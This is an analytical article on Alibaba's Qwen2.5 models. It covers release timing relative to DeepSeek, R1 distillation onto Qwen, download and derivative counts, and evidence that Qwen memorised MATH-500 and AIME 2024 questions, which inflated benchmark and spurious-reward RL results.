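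The same post ends with the team's hope that scaled-up reinforcement learning would improve its models' reasoning and enable them to "transcend human intelligence". The RLHF used in Qwen2.5-Max is unlikely to achieve this, because it rewards answers that people already prefer. R1's training relied heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. On such problems, a model can earn a reward for a solution that no human labeller would have thought of, so human judgement does not limit it in the same way. The team did not explain how far it expected this to extend to work without checkable answers.

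Lin's remarks were much more modest. In posts on 29 January he wrote that the flagship model, Qwen2.5-Max, "looks good at benchmarks" and asked people to judge it by using it. He also said that he loved Qwen2.5-VL, which people could download, just as much.

His views on DeepSeek in those weeks are poorly documented. In a conference talk later in 2025, transcribed in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025), he called Qwen2.5-Max's performance "very, very competitive" with Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so he too compared it with V3 rather than R1.

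### Was the release a response to DeepSeek?

In a story carried by Dawn and DW, Reuters argued that the unusual timing of Qwen2.5-Max's release, when most Chinese people were at home with their families, pointed to the pressure DeepSeek had put on its domestic rivals. A year later, a Reuters article in The Express Tribune still described Alibaba as "the first Chinese firm to respond to DeepSeek's viral ascent". Even the word "first" is doubtful, because the original Reuters story mentions ByteDance's update of 22 January.

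The Qwen team gives a different account. In the launch post, after describing DeepSeek-V3, it writes, "Concurrently, we are developing Qwen2.5-Max". The timing supports this, at least in relation to R1. The model's name in the API was qwen-max-2025-01-25, which suggests that the team had a finished version five days after R1 came out. If Qwen2.5-Max uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does, pretraining on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 13 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. Post-training would take more time. The model's true size is unknown, but the team almost certainly started pretraining before it saw R1.

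The same calculation does not rule out V3 as an influence, since V3 had been public for about a month by 25 January. The team praised the details in DeepSeek's paper, so it might plausibly have changed its training methods after reading them.

The release date is a separate matter, because a company can delay or rush the release of a finished model. Alibaba had reacted quickly to DeepSeek before. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens, Alibaba Cloud cut its own prices by up to 97%, according to DW. Schneider and colleagues reported that Chinese AI researchers and investors who met on 26 January 2025 thought large technology companies had to keep a low profile and could not release models too often. If they were right, a launch on Lunar New Year's Eve, one or two days after Qwen2.5-VL, was unusual.

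But there are also signs of an ordinary rush before the holiday. By 27 January, a post by Binyuan Hui of the Qwen team had led users to speculate about further releases, including an MoE model, according to AINews (2025), a machine-written digest of online discussion.

In an April 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, Zhou Jingren agreed that Alibaba gave some thought to competitors' schedules when timing its releases. But he said it could not predict them, and that trying to change the rhythm of research at short notice does not work. The interviewer, whose view was almost the opposite of Reuters's, was teasing Zhou about Alibaba's bad luck, since R1 had overshadowed Qwen2.5-Max and another company's popular product had appeared on the same day as Alibaba's next reasoning model.

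The evidence suggests that Alibaba would have released a model much like Qwen2.5-Max in early 2025 even without DeepSeek's success. That success may well have affected the exact release date, and it very probably affected the publicity, in which V3 was the main rival. Reuters and the Qwen team could both be largely right, because Reuters was writing about the release and the team about the development.

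### DeepSeek's reasoning in Qwen's models

The two companies competed, but each used the other's published work. The Qwen team had trained its Qwen2.5 assistants with GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. DeepSeek built most of the small models it released with R1 on Qwen2.5.

Those models came from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, most of them problems with R1's written reasoning and answers, and fine-tuned existing open models on them, as AINews (2025) reported on the day of the release. This produced six models, four from Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B) and two from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek did not train these models with reinforcement learning. It found that a small model did better by imitating R1 than by going through the same kind of reinforcement learning itself.

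The distilled models performed very well for their size. DeepSeek reported that the distilled Qwen 32B outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on various benchmarks. The distilled 7B scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for QwQ-32B-Preview, according to Neudata's *AI knowledge distillation*. QwQ was the Qwen team's reasoning model, released with open weights in November 2024, before R1. DeepSeek had thus made one of Qwen's smaller models slightly better at contest mathematics than a Qwen reasoning model more than four times its size. The lead amounts to less than two problems, though, since AIME 2024 has only 30.

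The four Qwen2.5 sizes that DeepSeek chose for distillation were all under the Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek did not use the 3B or the 72B, which had more restrictive terms, and its largest distilled model was a Llama 70B. Licensing may not have been the reason for these choices, because Llama has restrictions of its own, but the permissive licences made Qwen easy to use.

Other researchers then combined the two companies' work. By 24 January, Jiayi Pan of Berkeley had reproduced the method behind R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples. AINews' *TinyZero* (2025) put the cost at $30. Pan used a small Qwen model and simple number puzzles, so the result demonstrated the method but did not replicate R1 itself. Pandaily adds that the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li's team also trained reasoning models from Qwen very cheaply,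 and that Manus, a popular Chinese agent, used Qwen for planning.

Zhou told LatePost that Alibaba Cloud had offered DeepSeek's models to its customers from the start, so it could earn money from DeepSeek's popularity by renting out the computers that ran them. He also denied a report that over 20% of Qwen's developers had switched to DeepSeek, saying that Alibaba had seen no significant migration.

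### Adoption

By late April 2025, people had downloaded Qwen models 300 million times from Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope and similar sites, according to Pandaily. About 250 million of those downloads came in the previous seven months, roughly the period since Qwen2.5 launched. Developers had also published more than 100,000 derivatives, or models adapted from Qwen. Qwen had overtaken Llama in number of derivatives in October 2024, three months before R1's release, so its lead among developers predates the attention that DeepSeek brought to Chinese models.

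Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. More than 200,000 model pages on the site carried a Qwen tag, which is a looser measure. A March 2026 summary on Caixin's website reported that Qwen had over a billion downloads and more than 200,000 derivatives.

These figures cover every generation of Qwen, and the later figures include Qwen3, so they don't measure the popularity of Qwen2.5 alone. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. The count of derivatives is more informative, since someone had to adapt and publish each model, but it favours families with many small models. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on one graphics card, while R1 has 671 billion and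 needs a server just to run. The Qwen total also includes some of DeepSeek's influence, because most of the distilled R1 models that people could run at home were built on Qwen. In February 2026, DeepSeek had more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, and Qwen ranked fourth.

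## How the claims about benchmarks and scaling held up

The Qwen team presented Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, its largest open assistant, as competitive with Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. These are some of the scores in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests | 81.2 | 69.3 |
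| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| LiveBench | General abilities | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | College-level knowledge | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 86.6 | 89.0 |

Qwen led on seven of the 13 benchmarks in the full comparison and Llama on six, so it is fair to call Qwen "competitive". Qwen never trailed by more than 2.4 points, and it led by 9 to 14 on MATH, Arena-Hard and LiveCodeBench. The conclusion that Qwen, the smaller model, was better depends mostly on those three results, and the MATH score was later questioned.

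The team also reported results on an in-house test, where the 72B model scored 59.7 on mathematics questions, against 52.4 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 47.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. Even Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-4o, with 56.9. Outsiders can't tell whether the small Qwen models were remarkably good at mathematics or the test resembled their training data.

### The rule for removing test questions

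The team deleted training text that overlapped too much with a benchmark. It measured overlap by the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other tokens in between. The team deleted a training text if this series had at least 13 tokens and was at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts.

For a test question of 50 tokens and a longer web page, the threshold is 60% of 50, or 30 tokens. A word-for-word copy shares all 50, so the rule removes the page. A loose paraphrase that shares only 25 tokens in order stays in, as would most translations into Chinese. A question shorter than 13 tokens cannot trigger the rule. Such gaps are to be expected in any filter that compares wording, but the rule should catch exact copies of ordinary-length questions.

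### What Qwen2.5 remembered

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2025) reported a simple test for contamination, in which a model continues a benchmark question from its first part. A model that was not trained on the question may produce a sensible ending, but it will rarely match the exact wording. One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, opens with "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks how many such n make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

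The table gives the share of questions that each base model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

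The two AIME rows are especially useful to compare because the contests have the same format, but only the 2024 one took place before Qwen2.5 came out. Thirty questions is a small sample, but MATH-500 and LiveMathBench show the same contrast with more questions. The Qwen models did not recall every older test, since they could complete hardly any of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model reached the right answer when given only 60% of the question. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of questions and Llama for 2.4%. This comparison is weak because the Llama base model solved only 1.6% under the same settings even when given the whole question. The instruct models are a fairer comparison, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering 31.2% of the truncated questions correctly and its Llama counterpart 15.0%. Some truncated questions evidently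 contain enough information to solve or guess the answer, so the word-for-word completions are better evidence.

It is not clear how the questions got past the team's filter. The rule covered Qwen2.5-7B, yet that model exactly completed a fifth of the questions in MATH-500. The team may not have screened against every benchmark, or the filter may have missed some copies because web pages write formulas differently. Wu and colleagues suspect the questions came from public code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions, and acknowledge that removing all such copies from a web-scale crawl is very hard. None of this suggests that the team included the questions deliberately.

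### Why random rewards seemed to work

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain an odd result from the month before. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, but assigned rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Spurious rewards like this often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, another open model.

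Much of this gain may have nothing to do with mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when they wrapped each question in Qwen's chat format, and 72.2% when they gave it the bare question. As a base model, it had not learned the format, so learning the format alone could raise its score by about 22 points.

They still needed to explain why random rewards helped Qwen and not Llama, and their answer was that the training prompts Qwen to retrieve answers it has memorised. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model can have seen, with up to 20 steps each. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. Because the answers have many decimals, they gave partial credit for coming close:

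r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, and earns about 0.75.

With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, while inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports this conclusion but is not decisive. Long decimal arithmetic is not just newer to the model than competition mathematics but also different in kind, and a model could have tendencies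 that help with contest problems but not with dividing fractions.

Shao and colleagues had proposed just such a habit. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as a way of reasoning, without running it, and random rewards raised the share of answers that do this from 65% to over 90%. They attributed the increase to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% at most. A token at 85% has a ceiling of 102%, which it can never reach, so the limit holds back unlikely tokens and leaves likely ones free. Whatever the model already tends to do becomes more common. (Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think that what it amplifies is memory.)

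*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both accounts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved when they switched clipping off. Random rewards also helped DeepSeek's 8B Llama distilled from R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before unclipped training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not gain in the same way. Chen and colleagues infer that a model's strength matters more than contamination. But they also say that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama result is not a clean counterexample to the contamination explanation.

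Their mathematical argument is also incomplete. If a model writes G answers and n are correct, the correct answers together receive, on average, n(G − n)/G fewer units of credit under random rewards than under accurate grading. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, which is a good reason to expect less disruption in a strong model. However, this loss equals all the credit that accurate grading would have given, so on average random rewards favour neither right nor wrong answers, and the formula does not explain the improvement.

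*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a better challenge to the memory account because it replaced the training questions with random tokens. When an instruction to solve the mathematics problem preceded these tokens, random rewards raised the accuracy of a version of OLMo 2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern. A model cannot rehearse particular problems by training on gibberish, so random rewards must be able to bring out some general behaviour that it already has.

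In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. The model had become better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole, whereas Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers traced Qwen's recall of the answers to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting those layers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. They also treated Minerva Math as contaminated, though Wu and colleagues found almost no verbatim recall of it.

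Alibaba researchers co-wrote both *Exploration vs Exploitation* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, so the company had no single position on the matter. Several mechanisms probably contribute to the gains from random rewards. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500 does not depend on explaining those gains, because the completion test involves no reinforcement learning.

Qwen is a risky model for testing a new training method. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Someone who tested only Qwen might have concluded that accurate rewards barely matter.

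### What remains of the MATH scores

The score of 83.1 belongs to the 72B model, and Wu and colleagues tested no Qwen2.5 model larger than 7B. The 72B very likely memorized at least as much as the smaller models. Among the base models of Qwen3, the next generation, the rate of exact completion of MATH-500 questions rose with size, from 21.8% for the 4B to 32.0% for the 8B and 43.6% for the 14B. The post-trained versions completed only 5% to 7%, but this is weak evidence against memorization, since post-training teaches a model to answer questions and may have stopped it from continuing them.

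So the score of 83.1 is not a reliable measure of how the 72B would do on new competition problems, and its nine-point lead over Llama is doubtful too. Nobody knows how much memorisation inflated the score. The share of memorised questions isn't the number of points to subtract, because the model might have solved some of them anyway. The rise in MATH scores from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, which was part of the case for the new training data, may be inflated for the same reason.

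Qwen still has an advantage in mathematics on newer questions, at least among the small models. Over 16 attempts at each LiveMathBench question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 10.1% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 3.3%. Both scores are low because the test is hard, but the ratio is larger than on MATH-500, where the averages were 74.9% and 39.6%. Wu and colleagues themselves consider Qwen2.5 the stronger of the two at mathematics. Their study does not cover MMLU-Pro, GPQA or the chat and coding benchmarks. On LiveBench, whose changing questions are harder to memorise, the 72B Qwen2.5 model scored within a point of Llama 3.1 405B, which supports the Qwen team's general claim.

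### "Much room in pre-training"

Lin ended his June 2025 talk, which AI Engineer transcribed, with the team's plans. He began by saying that there was still "much room in pre-training", a view he called "something really different from what other people think". Many developers had by then turned to reinforcement learning. His reasons were that the team had good data it had not yet used and other data it had not cleaned well. It could also add images and other media, and more synthetic text. It might eventually change the training method, perhaps by using reinforcement learning during pretraining.

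He did not present this as an alternative to reinforcement learning (RL). He said developers had previously scaled up model size and pretraining data, and now also needed to scale up the computing used for RL, especially for long tasks in which a model acts, gets the result and continues reasoning. As evidence, he described a 32B model whose AIME 2024 score rose from about 65 to 80 during RL training. The gain is impressive, but AIME 2024 is one of the tests that Qwen2.5 had partly memorized, so the 2025 contest would have been better evidence.

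Qwen3 had come out shortly before the talk, and the team had already acted on the first of these beliefs. According to the Qwen3 paper, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, the pretraining data contained 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as for Qwen2.5, in 119 languages instead of 29. The team used Qwen2.5 models to produce much of the new text. The vision model extracted text from PDF-style documents and the language model cleaned it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. The general, mathematics and coding models generated trillions more as textbooks, exercises and code. This fits Lin's description of data that the team had not yet used.

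It is harder to establish how much the doubling of pretraining text helped. The loss formula predicts a smaller benefit from it than from the step from 7 to 18 trillion tokens, which increased the text more than two and a half times. Lin said that the 4B Qwen3 model competed with Qwen2.5-72B, which would be an enormous improvement, but he credited distillation from larger models and the ability to think before answering, neither of which results from more pretraining text.

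Comparing the base models is a better test of Lin's claim about pretraining, and Wu and colleagues ran them on questions too new for Qwen2.5 to have seen. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base each solved 9 of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B solved one of 30 and Qwen3-8B-Base solved three. Samples this small could easily hide a modest improvement, so the results do not refute Lin's claim, but they leave it without much clean support in mathematics.

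### Gains that benchmarks miss

In September 2025 Lin made a claim that is harder to test. He wrote that the improvements in Qwen3-Max-Preview, a new API-only model, were "not reflected by the common benchmarks", and that the results gave him confidence in scaling. He had made a similar point in January, when he asked people to judge Qwen2.5-Max by using it.

He could well have been right. A benchmark on which every good model scores 90% cannot show much progress, and a model that has partly memorised a benchmark may seem to have improved when it hasn't. But anyone who sets aside the usual measurements should name others. Useful ones would include blind votes between the new model and its predecessor on the same requests, fresh private questions, and long practical tasks with a clear test of success. Outsiders could run all of these through the API.

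Alibaba's users could not test the claim about scaling because they had only the finished model. A model may improve because of its size, its data or its post-training. To separate these effects, users would have needed a series of models that differed only in scale, and a prediction made before the largest one was finished. Alibaba may have this evidence.

That month Lin also said that outsiders had little idea how much work the team did on safety. This may be true, but the team had published so little about the safety of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 that outsiders had little way of knowing.

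Lin was confident in scaling but doubted that China would take the lead. At the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing in January 2026, he said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. In March, after leaving Alibaba, he published an essay on what he called agentic thinking, in which a model reasons in order to act and revises its plans as it sees the results. The essay develops his point from the previous June about learning from an environment, and agentic thinking is close to what his new company works on.

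### Where Qwen2.5-72B ranks now

Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page places the model on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. At its release it ranked 6th of the 75 models the research group tracked. It now ranks 173rd of 248, level with three others, including OpenAI's flagship of August 2024 and a Google model released five days after Qwen2.5. The index therefore supports the view that Alibaba had an open model close to the best closed ones that autumn. Qwen2-72B, released only three months earlier, scores five points lower.

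Qwen2.5-72B later fell in rank because better models came out, since its downloadable files have not changed. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, it scores 49% and the best model scores 97%. The gap is much wider on METR's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B's time horizon is about five minutes, compared with more than 17 hours for the best model on Epoch AI's list.
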